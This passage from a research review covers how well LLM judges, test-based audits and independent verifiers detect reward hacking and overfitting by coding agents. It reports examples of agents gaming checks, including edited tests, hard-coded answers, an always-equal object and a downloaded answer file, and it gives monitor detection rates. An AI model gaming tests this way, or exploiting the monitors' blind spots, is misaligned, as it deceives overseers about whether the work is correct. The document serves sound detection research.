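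Deshpande and colleagues report that engineers were good at recognizing both mechanical shortcuts, such as changing a test, and shortcuts that depended on the task's purpose. The models did much worse on the second kind. The engineers agreed well on whether a shortcut was present (Cohen's kappa 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement). On average, they rated the difficulty about midway between a few minutes of review and 15 minutes.

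This comparison favors the engineers because their verdicts helped decide which transcripts went into the benchmark. Deshpande and colleagues removed transcripts that the engineers rejected or strongly disagreed on, so shortcuts that people tend to miss were less likely to remain.

When the researchers read the models' reasoning about shortcuts the models had missed, they often found that a model had cleared the transcript because the user in it accepted the result, or because the agent had openly admitted a limitation. Models also dismissed some bad code as poor engineering rather than a hack. That difference hardly matters to a team that wants code to work on untested inputs. Several of TRACE's 54 kinds of hack also matter little to such a team. For example, an agent that pads its code with comments to look thorough may be gaming a quality score, but the code can still work on untested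 inputs.

### Tests that contradict the specification

In both TRACE and EvilGenie, somebody had to decide what counts as a shortcut. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided most of these decisions in *ImpossibleBench* by making tasks that no program can pass while following the written specification. They had a model change the tests to conflict with the specification, and told agents to follow the specification and stop if they found a faulty test.

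For the shop, they might change a test to expect a shipping charge of 5 euros on a 60-euro order. Or they might keep the original test, which expects 0, and add a second that expects 5 for the same order. An agent could pass both by editing the tests, or by counting calls and returning a different charge the second time. GPT-5 passed one such contradictory pair by returning an object that evaluated as equal to any text the test compared it with.

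Zhong and colleagues made these changes to 103 contest problems and to 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They had Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 check the transcripts of agents that passed for cheating. The two models caught 86% to 89% of the cheats on contest problems. On the SWE-bench tasks, which involve whole projects, Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%.

In one case, the task was to stop Django from using two outdated option names when it connects to a database. The altered test expected the old name to take priority if a user supplied both the old and the new one. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that did this and described it as backward compatibility. The judge accepted the explanation, although the code favored the names the task was meant to phase out. Because the code supports both names, a reader can see the fault only by checking which name takes priority against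 the purpose of the task.

Zhong and colleagues also ran the judges on transcripts from the original, unaltered tasks. They checked some of the flagged transcripts, and most did contain cheating. The share of flagged transcripts is therefore an upper limit on the false alarm rate, and the true rate is unknown.

When a cheat in ImpossibleBench goes undetected, the code may still follow the specification. Gabor and colleagues point out that many of the agents had corrected a faulty test, although they had been told not to touch the tests. On tasks with contradictory pairs of tests, Claude models cheated mostly by changing the tests, while OpenAI's models more often altered the program.

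### Why the detection rates differ

ImpossibleBench provides the best evidence that larger tasks are harder to judge. The detection rate was at least 20 points lower on project tasks than on contest problems, although the models, the instructions to the judge and the method of altering tests were the same. A contest solution fits on a page or two, but the evidence in a project may be spread over several files and dozens of commands, and an unusual line often has a legitimate explanation elsewhere.

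Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, found a similar drop with newer but inexpensive models. They compared public collections, two containing long agent transcripts (TRACE and METR's MALT) and four containing mostly short cases. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite classified 95.9% of the short cases correctly and 82.5% of the long transcripts. Accuracy fell by 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points for three other models, but a fifth, GPT-5 Nano, did better on the long transcripts. They caution that the collections also differ in their tasks, their kinds of shortcut and how people labeled them. They left out transcripts longer than 32,000 tokens (word fragments), so the drop on the longest ones could be larger.

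Blatant shortcuts are also easier to detect. The four stronger models with complete results were right about tampering with the scoring code in 98% to 100% of cases, but about gaming the tests, which includes hard-coding answers, in 79% to 92%. EvilGenie's positive cases were mostly hard-coded answers, while TRACE's were deliberately disguised.

That makes it hard to say which benchmark is closer to daily work. Agents in EvilGenie and ImpossibleBench chose their own shortcuts, though in folders or tasks set up to tempt them, while TRACE's shortcuts came from a model asked to write them. Shetty and Jain (2025) judged patches that agents had written for GSO, a benchmark about making software faster. They queried GPT-5 several times per patch and took a majority vote, which classified about 30% of the solutions as reward hacks. They tuned the system by checking hundreds of the hacks it had detected.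 Those checks can show whether a detected hack is real, but not which hacks the system missed.

The judge's instructions may explain part of TRACE's low scores. The published prompt describes the input as multiple transcripts and instructs the model to compare them to find outliers. If Deshpande and colleagues used the same prompt for single transcripts, as their paper suggests, they asked GPT-5.2 to find outliers when it had only one transcript. Quan and colleagues asked about one transcript at a time, in plainer terms. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's overall result implies that it judged at least about 68% of the TRACE transcripts correctly, even if it made no mistakes on MALT. For this small model, which saw each transcript alone, that corresponds to a macro F1 of at least 63%.

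A judge also does better with more evidence. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.4 the problem, the final program, the tests before and after the agent's edits, and the execution results. People who reviewed 305 of the cases without seeing the model's labels agreed with 97.0% of them. These reviewers had help from a language model, which may have raised the agreement. The programs were also short, and nearly all the shortcuts came from prompts that allowed or encouraged them.

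Jiang and colleagues also found 150 programs that contained shortcuts but passed all 12 held-out tests for their problem. Nearly all of these had special branches for the visible inputs alongside a routine that also solved the held-out cases. A reader would be right to object to the branches, and a team could delete them and keep the rest.

Some evidence of overfitting isn't in the code. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to work out which records in a data set belonged to the same customer. It found the answer file online, downloaded it and converted it into the required format. The result was correct, and neither running the tests nor reading the submitted file could distinguish it from honest work. On a small sample, a detector that used only transcripts was right about such runs 36% of the time, while a system that also recorded what happened on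 the host machine was right 96% of the time.

### Judges from late 2026

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (November 2026) reports the most recent of these measurements, in which four models with downloadable weights judged 1,577 coding cases.

| Judge | Shortcuts caught | Honest cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.1% | 4.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 84.2% | 11.1% |
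| Qwen3 235B | 67.3% | 3.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 67.0% | 4.2% |

The results imply that more than a third of the cases contained a shortcut. If only one program in 20 contained one, about half the alarms from Kimi K2.5, the best of the four, would be false.

None of these studies tested how well the strongest models of late 2026 detect overfitting in large projects. The nearest evidence is the Django study by Shen and colleagues, where Claude 5.5 reviewers accepted many of the wrong changes even though they could run the code. Those reviewers were judging whether a change was correct, which is harder than spotting a lookup table. An agent that misunderstands a case leaves no suspicious branch or edited test, so the reviewer has to think of an input on which the code fails.

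## Review that must produce a failing test

Several systems from 2025 and 2026 act on a reviewer's objection only if the reviewer backs it with a test that the code fails. Anyone can rerun the test instead of trusting the reviewer's account of what the code does. But the test may be wrong, and then the system rejects good code.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, used such a system to audit 4,487 coding-task attempts that had passed their benchmarks' tests. The system, TestJack, refuted 1,545 of them (34.4%). No person labeled the attempts, so the figure depends on how well TestJack distinguishes faults from harmless differences.

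### Three conditions for a witness test

TestJack refutes a change with a witness test, which must check something the task requires, pass on the reference patch, and fail on the reviewed change.

The shop's program that waives the shipping charge only when the total is exactly 60 euros passes both of the shop's tests, which try totals of 60 and 20. Suppose the reference patch is the program that compares the total with 50, and a reviewer tries four new tests.

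| New test | Does the specification support it? | Reference patch | Reviewed change | Witness test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An order of 80 euros ships free | Yes | Passes | Fails | Yes |
| An order of 30 euros costs 5 euros to ship | Yes | Passes | Passes | No |
| An order of 45 euros ships free | No | Fails | Fails | No |
| A total entered as the text "80" causes an error | No | Passes | Fails | No |

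The test at 80 meets all three conditions. The specification makes orders of 50 euros or more free, the reference patch returns 0, and the reviewed change returns 5.

The test at 45 is a false oracle because it would fail a correct program as well as the faulty change under review. Running it on the reference patch reveals the error.

The last test passes on the reference patch and fails on the change, so it is harder to dismiss. Python raises an error if a program checks whether a piece of text is at least 50, but not if it checks whether the text equals 60. The two programs therefore treat the text "80" differently, although the shop never said what should happen in that case. Only the condition about the requirement rules this test out.

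### When a difference is not a fault

Such differences are common in real code. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined patches that three coding agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified and that passed its tests. Their tool, PatchDiff, shows a language model the agent's patch and the reference patch, and asks it for tests that pass under one and fail under the other. PatchDiff found at least one such test for 29.6% of the patches.

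Wang and colleagues then inspected 77 of the differing patches by hand. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. They could not decide about the other 51, because the issues did not specify the behavior on which the patches differed.

One of the incorrect patches was for SymPy, the mathematics library. Under a setting that postpones evaluation, SymPy wrongly rejected ordinary points as having imaginary coordinates. The agent's patch turned off the check for imaginary coordinates whenever that setting was on. This removed the error, but SymPy then also accepted points whose coordinates really were imaginary. The reference patch repaired the check, and PatchDiff's test showed the difference by trying to create a point with imaginary coordinates.

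One case from Matplotlib, a plotting library, was undecidable. Users could not save certain figures because one part, the canvas, could not be written to the file. The agent's patch leaves the canvas out, so a loaded figure has none, while the reference patch keeps it accessible. The only request in the issue was to fix the saving error, and Wang and colleagues found nothing in the project that required the canvas to be available after loading.

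A reviewer who treated every difference as a fault would have rejected all 77 patches but had clear grounds for rejecting only 22. Half of those 22 also failed existing project tests that the benchmark did not run, so running a project's whole test suite is a sensible step before writing new tests.

### How TestJack audits a change

TestJack also checks the requirement. It uses one agent to look for faults and another to review the tests. Yao and colleagues ran the audits with GPT-5.5.

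The audit agent starts with three copies of the project: one with the reviewed change, one with the reference patch, and one with neither. An official test that passes on the copy with neither is not evidence that the change solved the task. The agent then breaks the prompt into separate, testable requirements. For each one, it notes whether the official tests cover it and whether the change appears to implement it.

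Next, the agent inspects the change. It identifies which new lines the official tests never run, since those tests would miss a fault there. It also looks for ordinary bugs and for signs of reward hacking, such as stored answers or code that checks whether a test is running. If time allows, it uses mutation testing, which introduces small deliberate errors into the code to see whether any test fails. If none does, the tests do not adequately check the behavior that the error affected.

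For every suspected fault, the agent writes a test in the project's test framework, then runs it on the change and on the reference patch. It gets up to three rounds of writing and checking tests.

A reviewer agent then compares each test with the prompt. Its instructions are to treat the prompt as the only authority on what the product should do, and not to infer requirements from the reference patch. It rejects tests that require an exact error message, a particular internal structure or an edge-case rule that the prompt does not support. If the change fails at least one of the remaining tests, TestJack counts it as refuted.

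Running the code shows whether the second and third conditions hold. The first condition, that the task requires the behavior, still depends on how a language model interprets the prompt.

A fault in the reference patch can also hide the same fault in the change under review. If the shop's developers had wrongly used the total before discounts, their reference patch would fail a correct test of the voucher basket. TestJack would discard that test, and a change with the same mistake would pass review. Yao and colleagues assume that the reference patch does everything the prompt requires. This assumption is not always safe, since Cognition's auditors often found problems with edge cases in merged code.

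### What the audit refuted

Yao and colleagues audited attempts by Claude Opus, GPT and Gemini models on five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Passing attempts | Refuted | Share refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 | 18.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 751 | 219 | 29.2% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 | 53.6% |
| Total | 4,487 | 1,545 | 34.4% |

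If all the refutations are right, the agents solved 33.2% of the 8,862 attempts in the study rather than 50.6%.

The total mostly reflects DeepSWE, which accounts for four in five of the refutations. Without it, the share falls to 18.6%. DeepSWE is a set of 113 long tasks that its makers wrote from scratch, with tests intended to accept any correct solution. The SWE-Marathon figure comes from only two tasks, too few to judge that benchmark by. The mix of models also differed between benchmarks, with all the attempts on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro coming from GPT-5.6 Sol, so the table cannot show how much of the variation is due to the tasks.

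One of the clearest faults was in a change to Navidrome, a music server. The task was to record which image files belong to each album, and the prompt explicitly required a new database column for their locations. The benchmark graded the change with only one test, which checks whether a folder scan finds `cover.jpg`. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the scanning code and added the new field to the program's album record, but never created the column. TestJack's witness test set up a temporary database with the application's own code and looked for the column. The column was present with the reference patch and missing with GPT-5.6 Sol's change. Some of Navidrome's existing tests failed for the same reason, but the benchmark does not run them.

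A case from Open Library, an online book catalog, depends more on how one reads the prompt. Readers can attach notes to books, and the agent had to handle moving notes to a catalog entry that already held conflicting ones. The reference patch leaves conflicting notes where they are, moves the others, and counts the failures. GPT-5.6 Sol's change abandoned the whole move at the first conflict and always reported one failure. The official test contains one conflict and nothing else to move, so both versions pass.

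TestJack's tests included several conflicts, and a conflict alongside a note that could move. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a reader could take the prompt as permission to stop the whole move, because it describes its example as one failure and specifies that notes remain unchanged in a conflict. They therefore rely on the test with a movable note and one that calls the underlying function directly, rather than on the constant 1. They do not claim that the model meant to cheat.

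### Reusing tests on other attempts

A full audit needs a long agent session for each attempt. Yao and colleagues' cost figures imply that it cost roughly $9 per attempt on DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon. The team also built a cheaper variant for these three benchmarks, which have many attempts at each task.

The cheaper variant first looks for requirements that the official tests miss and writes tests for them, without seeing any attempts. It then audits up to three randomly chosen attempts per task. Whenever an audit produces a witness test, TestJack runs that test on all the remaining attempts at the task, which costs very little.

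This variant cost $4,037, or 15.4% as much as the full audit, and found 72.4% of the attempts that the full audit had refuted. The tests written without seeing an attempt found only 13.4%. In Yao and colleagues' example, the task involved cookies, the small records that websites store in a browser. The prompt said that a "secure" cookie should travel only over HTTPS. One change also sent such cookies over the encrypted form of another protocol, WebSocket. A reviewer with only the prompt might never think to test WebSocket, but a reviewer who reads the change can see it in the condition that decides when to send the cookie.

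The cheaper variant also refuted more attempts than the full audit, 1,863 against 1,265. The full audit agreed with only 49.2% of those refutations, so the cheaper variant of TestJack refuted about 950 attempts that the full audit cleared.

Yao and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to underspecified prompts. In the full audit, an agent considers each failure together with the change that caused it. A variant that uses less compute runs an accepted test on every other attempt without judging the new failures. If the test enforces only one of two reasonable readings of the prompt, it can reject every attempt that follows the other.

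This happened with a task for Textual, a library for building text-based interfaces. The prompt required a flag called `is_following_end` on a scrolling log but did not define it. The flag could mean that the view is at the end of the log, or that the view will also follow new entries automatically. The two readings differ only when automatic scrolling is off. All 30 audited attempts failed the test because they used the first reading, while the reference patch uses the second.

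Yao and colleagues use a rule to identify underspecified prompts. If the prompt states a requirement, they fault any attempt that violates it. If the requirement is only implied, they consider the prompt underspecified when more than half of the models usually skip the requirement. By this rule, 29 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks and both SWE-Marathon tasks have underspecified prompts.

The rule is a rough guide at best. Yao and colleagues note that models may share a misreading, or skip work they understood but expected nobody to test. The rule can also fail in the other direction. Suppose the shop's reference patch uses the total after discounts, and most models do the same. The rule would then refute the few that use the total before discounts, although the prompt doesn't specify which total to use.

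The 950 disputed attempts probably have two explanations. The full audit may have missed real faults in some of them, which would make its 34.4% too low. The reviewer agent may also have accepted tests that the prompt did not support. If so, some of the full audit's own refutations are also doubtful, because they depend on the same kind of judgment. The 49.2% measures agreement between two automated methods, and Yao and colleagues had no human labels to show which was right.

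### Rajan's check of tests and judges

Rajan's audit (first published in June 2026, third version in November) gives a better idea of how often the parts of such a system go wrong. It began with 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. A model acting as an attacker saw the issue, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference patch, and tried to write a patch that passed the tests without solving the issue. Rajan then ran each passing patch and the reference patch on the same probe inputs, and called a task "hackable" if any of its passing patches behaved differently from the reference.

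| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Hackable on an input that the issue states |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, average of three runs | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without the reference excerpt, average of three runs | 32.0% | 10.2% |

Some of the patches are blatant, such as a Django patch that returns the fixed value `b'memoryview'` for every input of a certain type. But Rajan's definition, like PatchDiff's, also covers harmless differences, so the last column is the safer estimate of how many tasks have tests that a wrong patch can pass. All these rates show what could pass the tests if a model were trying to beat them. An agent trying to solve the task may submit such patches far less often.

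The comparison with the reference patch also revealed an error in the other direction. When the attacker could not see the reference, 28 of its 91 passing patches were the reference fix itself, perhaps because the shortest way to pass the tests for a small bug is to fix it.

Rajan next had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to block the bad patches. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result on the reference patch, 65 (61.9%) failed on it. In a separate run, one faulty test expected Django's `escape()` function to decode HTML codes, although the function is meant to encode. A reviewer without a reference patch would have had to read the tests to catch such mistakes.

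An LLM judge that read the tests was not much help in deciding whether each would block the bad patch it targeted. Rajan could check 61 of its positive verdicts by running the code, and 30 were wrong. In 14 cases the test failed on the reference patch, and in the other 16 it passed on both patches, so it did not block the bad one. In one set of runs, the judge rated seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired by new tests, but running the tests confirmed only one.

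Claude Sonnet 4 was an old model by November 2026, and a newer one would probably write better tests. But running a test on both patches takes little effort, and it would have caught all 30 errors.

### Rewarded patches in training data

Rajan also examined patches that agents wrote while doing ordinary tasks. The patches came from records of agents' work released by SWE-smith, a project that generates coding tasks. Its developers had kept only the records whose patches passed the tests, and had used them to train a coding model.

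Rajan got usable comparisons with the reference fix for 873 of these patches. Of those, 530 behaved differently from the reference on some input, including 169 that differed on a case the issue describes. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the 169 and classified 60 as wrong fixes, or 6.9% of the 873. One of these removed a check that a login service was using a secure connection. The model classified another 91 as harmless differences, such as a different ordering of results, and left 18 undecided.

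Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed the same 169 cases without seeing the first verdicts. It agreed that 56 of the 60 fixes were wrong and judged 32 others wrong too. The two reviews agreed on whether a fix was wrong in 79% of cases (Cohen's kappa 0.58, which is moderate). A fresh copy of Opus 5.5 reviewed a random 40 of the cases and agreed with the first review on 90% of them and with the second on 88%.

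The share of wrong fixes is 6.4% if both of the first two reviewers must object, and 10.5% if one objection is enough. No person labeled the cases. All three reviews came from Claude models, which may make the same mistakes, so the true share could lie outside that range.

In 15 of the cases that the first review classified as harmless, the agent's patch followed the issue more closely than the reference fix did. Grading against the reference fix would have penalized those patches.

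### Two estimates for DeepSWE

Rajan and TestJack both audited DeepSWE, with very different results. Rajan compared 1,344 passing patches from five leading models with the reference patches, and 542 of them (40%) gave a different answer on a requirement stated in the instructions. Two models judged the differences independently and agreed that 47 of the patches were wrong. A stricter model review confirmed 12 of those as wrong, classified 20 as harmless and left 15 undecided. The confirmed errors amount to 0.9% of the patches, whereas TestJack refuted 43.5% of its DeepSWE attempts.

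The 40% that differed is close to TestJack's 43.5%. This may be a coincidence, since the audits used different attempts and different versions of DeepSWE, but it suggests that they found a similar amount of unusual behavior and differed mainly in how much of it they counted as wrong. Rajan's procedure clears a patch if any review leaves doubt that the patch is wrong, and Rajan describes the result as a lower bound. TestJack refutes an attempt based on a single test that its reviewer agent accepts.

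Until people label a sample of these differences, the share of DeepSWE passes that are wrong could be almost anywhere between the two figures. The estimates for SWE-bench Verified are much closer together. TestJack refuted 7.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's passing attempts, and Wang and colleagues estimated that 11.0% of the older tools' passing patches were incorrect. SWE-bench Verified tasks are mostly small bug fixes, so what the prompt requires is probably less open to dispute.

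### Reviewing without a reference patch

In ordinary development, nobody has a reference patch, meaning a correct version of the change to compare with. TestJack's published instructions let the audit agent work without one. It may justify an expected result from a clear statement in the specification, from the project's established behavior, or by writing a small implementation of its own. But all five benchmarks supplied a reference patch, so Yao and colleagues have no results for audits without one.

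*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a method that needs no reference patch. A model writes a test from the issue and the change, and the system first runs it on the old code. The system keeps the test only if the old code fails it because the requested behavior is missing. It then runs the test on the changed code and accepts the change if the code passes or rejects it if the code fails.

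This method works well for some faults. In one of their examples, a Django filter option should accept only true or false, and the agent's change rejects any value that is not in the list `(True, False)`. But Python treats the number 1 as equal to `True`, so the check also accepts 1. A reader can easily miss this, but a test that tries 1 would expose it.

Running a test on the old code is a weaker check than running it on a reference patch. It removes tests that pass without the change, but it can't show that a test's expected result is right. As with FrontierCode's check of agents' own tests, a test that expects the wrong result can also fail on the old code, and the system would then keep that test and reject a correct program.

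Guo and colleagues tried the method on changes written by GPT-5.4. Of the changes that failed a generated test, 82% were wrong. Only 30% of those that passed were correct, about the same as the rate among all submitted changes in that set, so passing was almost no evidence that a change was correct. Both percentages are imprecise because generated tests and a simple code check together settled only about 20 changes.

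The system had no usable test for most changes, so it sent them to a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B. Overall, the system caught 76% of faulty submissions but rejected 66% of acceptable ones. The small model made 19 of the 21 wrong rejections, so missing tests caused more of these errors than bad tests did.

When Guo and colleagues gave six models the results of the official tests instead, two of the models judged all 122 changes correctly. The same tests had determined which changes counted as correct, so the perfect scores are less impressive than they sound. The result does confirm that a fairly weak reviewer can judge changes correctly if given a test it can trust.

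Stricter instructions might prevent some false oracles. *ExecCritic* (2026) tells its test-writing agent to work out the expected behavior only from the issue, the public documentation, and the current code and tests. The agent may require an exact value or message only if one of those sources specifies it. An agent that followed this rule would not have demanded the exact warning text in the scikit-learn task from SWE-bench. But the rule doesn't help when none of the sources specifies the expected behavior. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) argues that this is usual, because people often cannot state everything they expect until a counterexample shows them what they left out.

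### Testing general properties

A reviewer can sometimes avoid specifying an exact result by writing a property-based test, which states a rule that should hold for many inputs. A tool then generates inputs and looks for one that breaks the rule. For the shop, one rule is that a larger order never costs more to ship than a smaller one. The program that checks for exactly 60 euros breaks this rule because it charges nothing to ship a 60-euro order but 5 euros to ship an 80-euro order. The test needs neither a reference patch nor an expected charge for either order.

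*Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025) describes an agent that does this for Python projects. It infers properties, then writes and runs tests for them. When a test fails, the agent works through a list of criteria to decide whether it has found a real bug. If so, it writes a report with a short program that reproduces the failure.

*A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026) tried the approach on compilers, databases and other large systems, using Claude Opus 5. Of the properties the agent tested, 78% were stated in documentation. The researchers sent developers 180 bug reports. The developers confirmed 65 as new bugs and rejected three. Another 44 described real bugs that somebody else had already reported, and the remaining 68 had no verdict.

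This is the best evidence that an agent can find real faults without a reference patch and raise few false alarms. But the agent was looking for any bug in released software, so it could choose well-documented functions and drop doubtful findings, while a reviewer has to judge the particular change it is given. The reports also can't show how many bugs the agent missed. And properties drawn from documentation inherit any errors or gaps in it. If the shop's help page doesn't mention vouchers, no property drawn from it will settle how to treat them.

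### Asking the author at Meta

*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes tests for risky code changes before engineers merge them. A test is of interest if it passes on the old code and fails on the changed code, which means the change altered existing behavior.

A test that passes before a change and fails after it can reveal accidental damage, such as a change to the shop's shipping code that also puts invoices a cent off, but not that a new feature is incomplete. Suppose the shop's old code charged 5 euros for shipping on every order. The overfitted program still charges that on an 80-euro order, so a test expecting the charge would pass both before and after the change. The correct program ships that order for free, so it would fail the test and trigger a false alarm.

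Most alarms are false, and some have nothing to do with the change. Becker and colleagues found tests that failed because they relied on private parts of the code, or because the model built a faulty stand-in for another component. Engineers reviewed 600 alarms by hand to learn the common patterns, and LLM judges now filter out the least promising alarms.

In September and October 2025, the team contacted 41 engineers about alarms that looked real. Eight alarms were real faults, and four of those would have caused serious failures. About four out of five messages were false alarms, even after people had selected them. Engineers could dismiss a false alarm within minutes because the team described how the behavior had changed and asked whether they had expected it, so they didn't have to read a test.

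That question can also reveal a mistaken requirement. For the shop's 55-euro basket with a voucher, the message would be that shipping used to cost 5 euros and is now free. Someone who knows how the shop treats vouchers could answer at once, even if the specification left this case out. If an agent wrote the change and the person who submitted it has never thought about vouchers, the answer may be no better than the agent's guess.

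## An experiment on independence between builder and verifier

A second reviewer is useful only if it catches faults that the first one misses. Suppose two reviewers each catch 60 of the 100 faults in a set of changes. If their misses are unrelated, the second reviewer catches 60% of the 40 faults the first one missed, which leaves 16. If both miss the same 40 faults, all 40 remain.

Recall can't distinguish these cases, since each reviewer scores 60% in both. Reviewers may miss the same faults because they misread the specification in the same way or find the same parts of the code difficult. A reviewer may also have seen the author's reasoning and accepted it. Such overlap is a worry when one model both writes and reviews code, as at OpenAI. In October 2026, Sion and April, who also described the four gaps between what people need and what the software does, published an experiment on how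 much a separate verifier adds, a question much older than AI agents.

### Programs that fail together

Some engineers of safety-critical systems hoped to make software more reliable through N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority's answer. This gain in reliability depends on the versions failing on different inputs. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

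Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a version they trusted.

They also calculated how often versions would fail together by coincidence. If version i fails a test with probability pᵢ and the failures are unrelated, the chance that no version fails is:

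P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

The chance that exactly one version fails, P₁, follows from the same probabilities, and the chance that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the students' failure rates, two or more versions should fail together on about 126 tests in a million. They did so on 1,255 tests, although six of the programs never failed and the rest were right more than 99% of the time.

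Several students had made the same mistakes. One task was to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which a program can do by measuring the angle at one of them. The angle is 180 degrees if that point lies between the other two and 0 degrees if it lies at one end. More than one student checked for only one of these angles. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification, which had been used in an earlier experiment. Supporters of N-version programming disputed their work, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

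In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. Of the 69 programs they requested, 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million further tests, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many of the faulty programs misjudged whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They measured the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form a triangle with an obtuse angle, a smaller circle also contains them. Programs written by different agents and in different programming languages shared this mistake.

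Majority votes still helped, with groups of three programs failing 131 tests on average, compared with 387 for a single program. However, one bad program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures, and a vote easily removes an outlier like that. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), which used 224 contest-style problems, votes among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs' failures were unrelated. When all the programs came from the same model, the figure was below 30%.

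### Faults that several reviewers miss

Those experiments compared programs, but reviewers also miss some of the same errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, a third of them code and the rest tutorials and presentation scripts. A fresh session of the same model found 56 of the errors, and GPT-5.4 found 64. Because 35 errors were found by both, 65 went undetected, compared with about 54 if the misses had been unrelated.

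Two fresh Claude sessions found 64 errors between them, compared with 85 for the mixed pair. But two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. Song matched findings to errors automatically, without checking the matches by hand, and couldn't verify the records of the Claude reviews against raw output.

People and AI reviewers also tend to miss the same bugs. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, traced 1,000 bugs in open-source projects to the pull requests that contained them. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before merging. The best AI reviewer, using Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6% of those bugs but only 64.2% of the ones people had missed. Together, the people and the AI caught 82.1% of all the bugs. If the AI's catches had been spread evenly across both halves, the combined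 figure would have been 86%. The difference probably arises because some bugs are harder for any reviewer to catch.

Asking the same model again also helps less than independent readings would. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026), GPT-5.6 Terra reviewed 110 faulty functions that had passed their visible tests. A single reading caught 10.7% of them on average, and eight readings together caught 30.0%. Eight independent readings at that rate would have caught about 60%. The eight readings together also flagged 16.0% of correct functions.

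Models from three families all missed the same 57 of the 110 faulty functions. Two models later judged that in 44 of these cases, the specification didn't determine the result the hidden tests expected. Dong added this classification after seeing the results, and one of the judging models had also run the study. If the classification is right, many of the shared misses came from unclear requirements, and a more diverse group of reviewers still couldn't have found the expected result in the specification.

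Results from other tasks also suggest that adding models has limited value. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine LLM judges on a non-coding task were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they are more likely to give the same wrong answer if they come from the same developer or if both are highly accurate. A team that switches to stronger reviewers may therefore catch more faults, but a fault that one reviewer misses may be more likely to get past the others too.

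### How Sion and April tested a separate verifier

Sion and April compared the tests a builder writes for its own program with tests from a separate verifier. The verifier worked in a fresh context, so it saw none of the builder's conversation or tests. In some runs, the verifier was also a model from another provider. Sion and April registered their two main hypotheses and their planned analysis before the runs began.

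The experiment used three small Python services, each with ten written requirements. The researchers wrote one, for documents and payments. Models from Mistral and Qwen wrote the others, for booking rooms and lending equipment. Each service came with a reference program, a few visible tests and a larger hidden test suite. The services had 46 planted faults in total. Each was a small edit that made the reference program fail the hidden tests while still passing the visible ones.

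Claude Sonnet 5.5, the builder, wrote a program and its own tests from the specification and the visible tests. It had up to five rounds to revise its program and tests. The full verification then had two phases.

In Phase A, the verifier saw only the specification and the name of the class or function to test. Its tests couldn't change after this phase. Because it hadn't seen the program, it couldn't mistake what the code did for what the specification required.

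In Phase B, the verifier could also read the program and add tests. It then received up to six copies of the program with small deliberate errors that its tests had missed, and could write tests to catch them. For the shop's shipping rule, a Phase A verifier could write a test for an order of exactly 50 euros from the specification alone. If it did not, a Phase B copy that checked for "more than 50" instead of "50 or more" would expose the missing test.

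When the builder's program failed a test, the builder learned which input had caused the failure, what the program had done and which requirement the program had apparently violated. It didn't see the test, so it couldn't write code just to pass it. The builder could fix the program or reject the objection, for up to three rounds.

This setup covers only part of what independence can mean. Sion and April also argue that the builder shouldn't be able to start, configure or stop its verifier, and that the verifier shouldn't be rewarded when the builder succeeds. They didn't vary either condition.

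### What the separate verifier detected

Sion and April ran each finished set of tests on the 46 faulty programs and repeated the whole process five times for each service. They gave no credit for tests that also failed on the reference program.

| Tests written by | Documents and payments | Room booking | Equipment loans | All faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% |
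| Same model, Phase A only | 84.3% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 90.6% |
| Same model, Phase B only | 91.4% | 96.5% | 93.3% | 93.7% |
| Same model, both phases | 92.9% | 100.0% | 93.3% | 95.4% |
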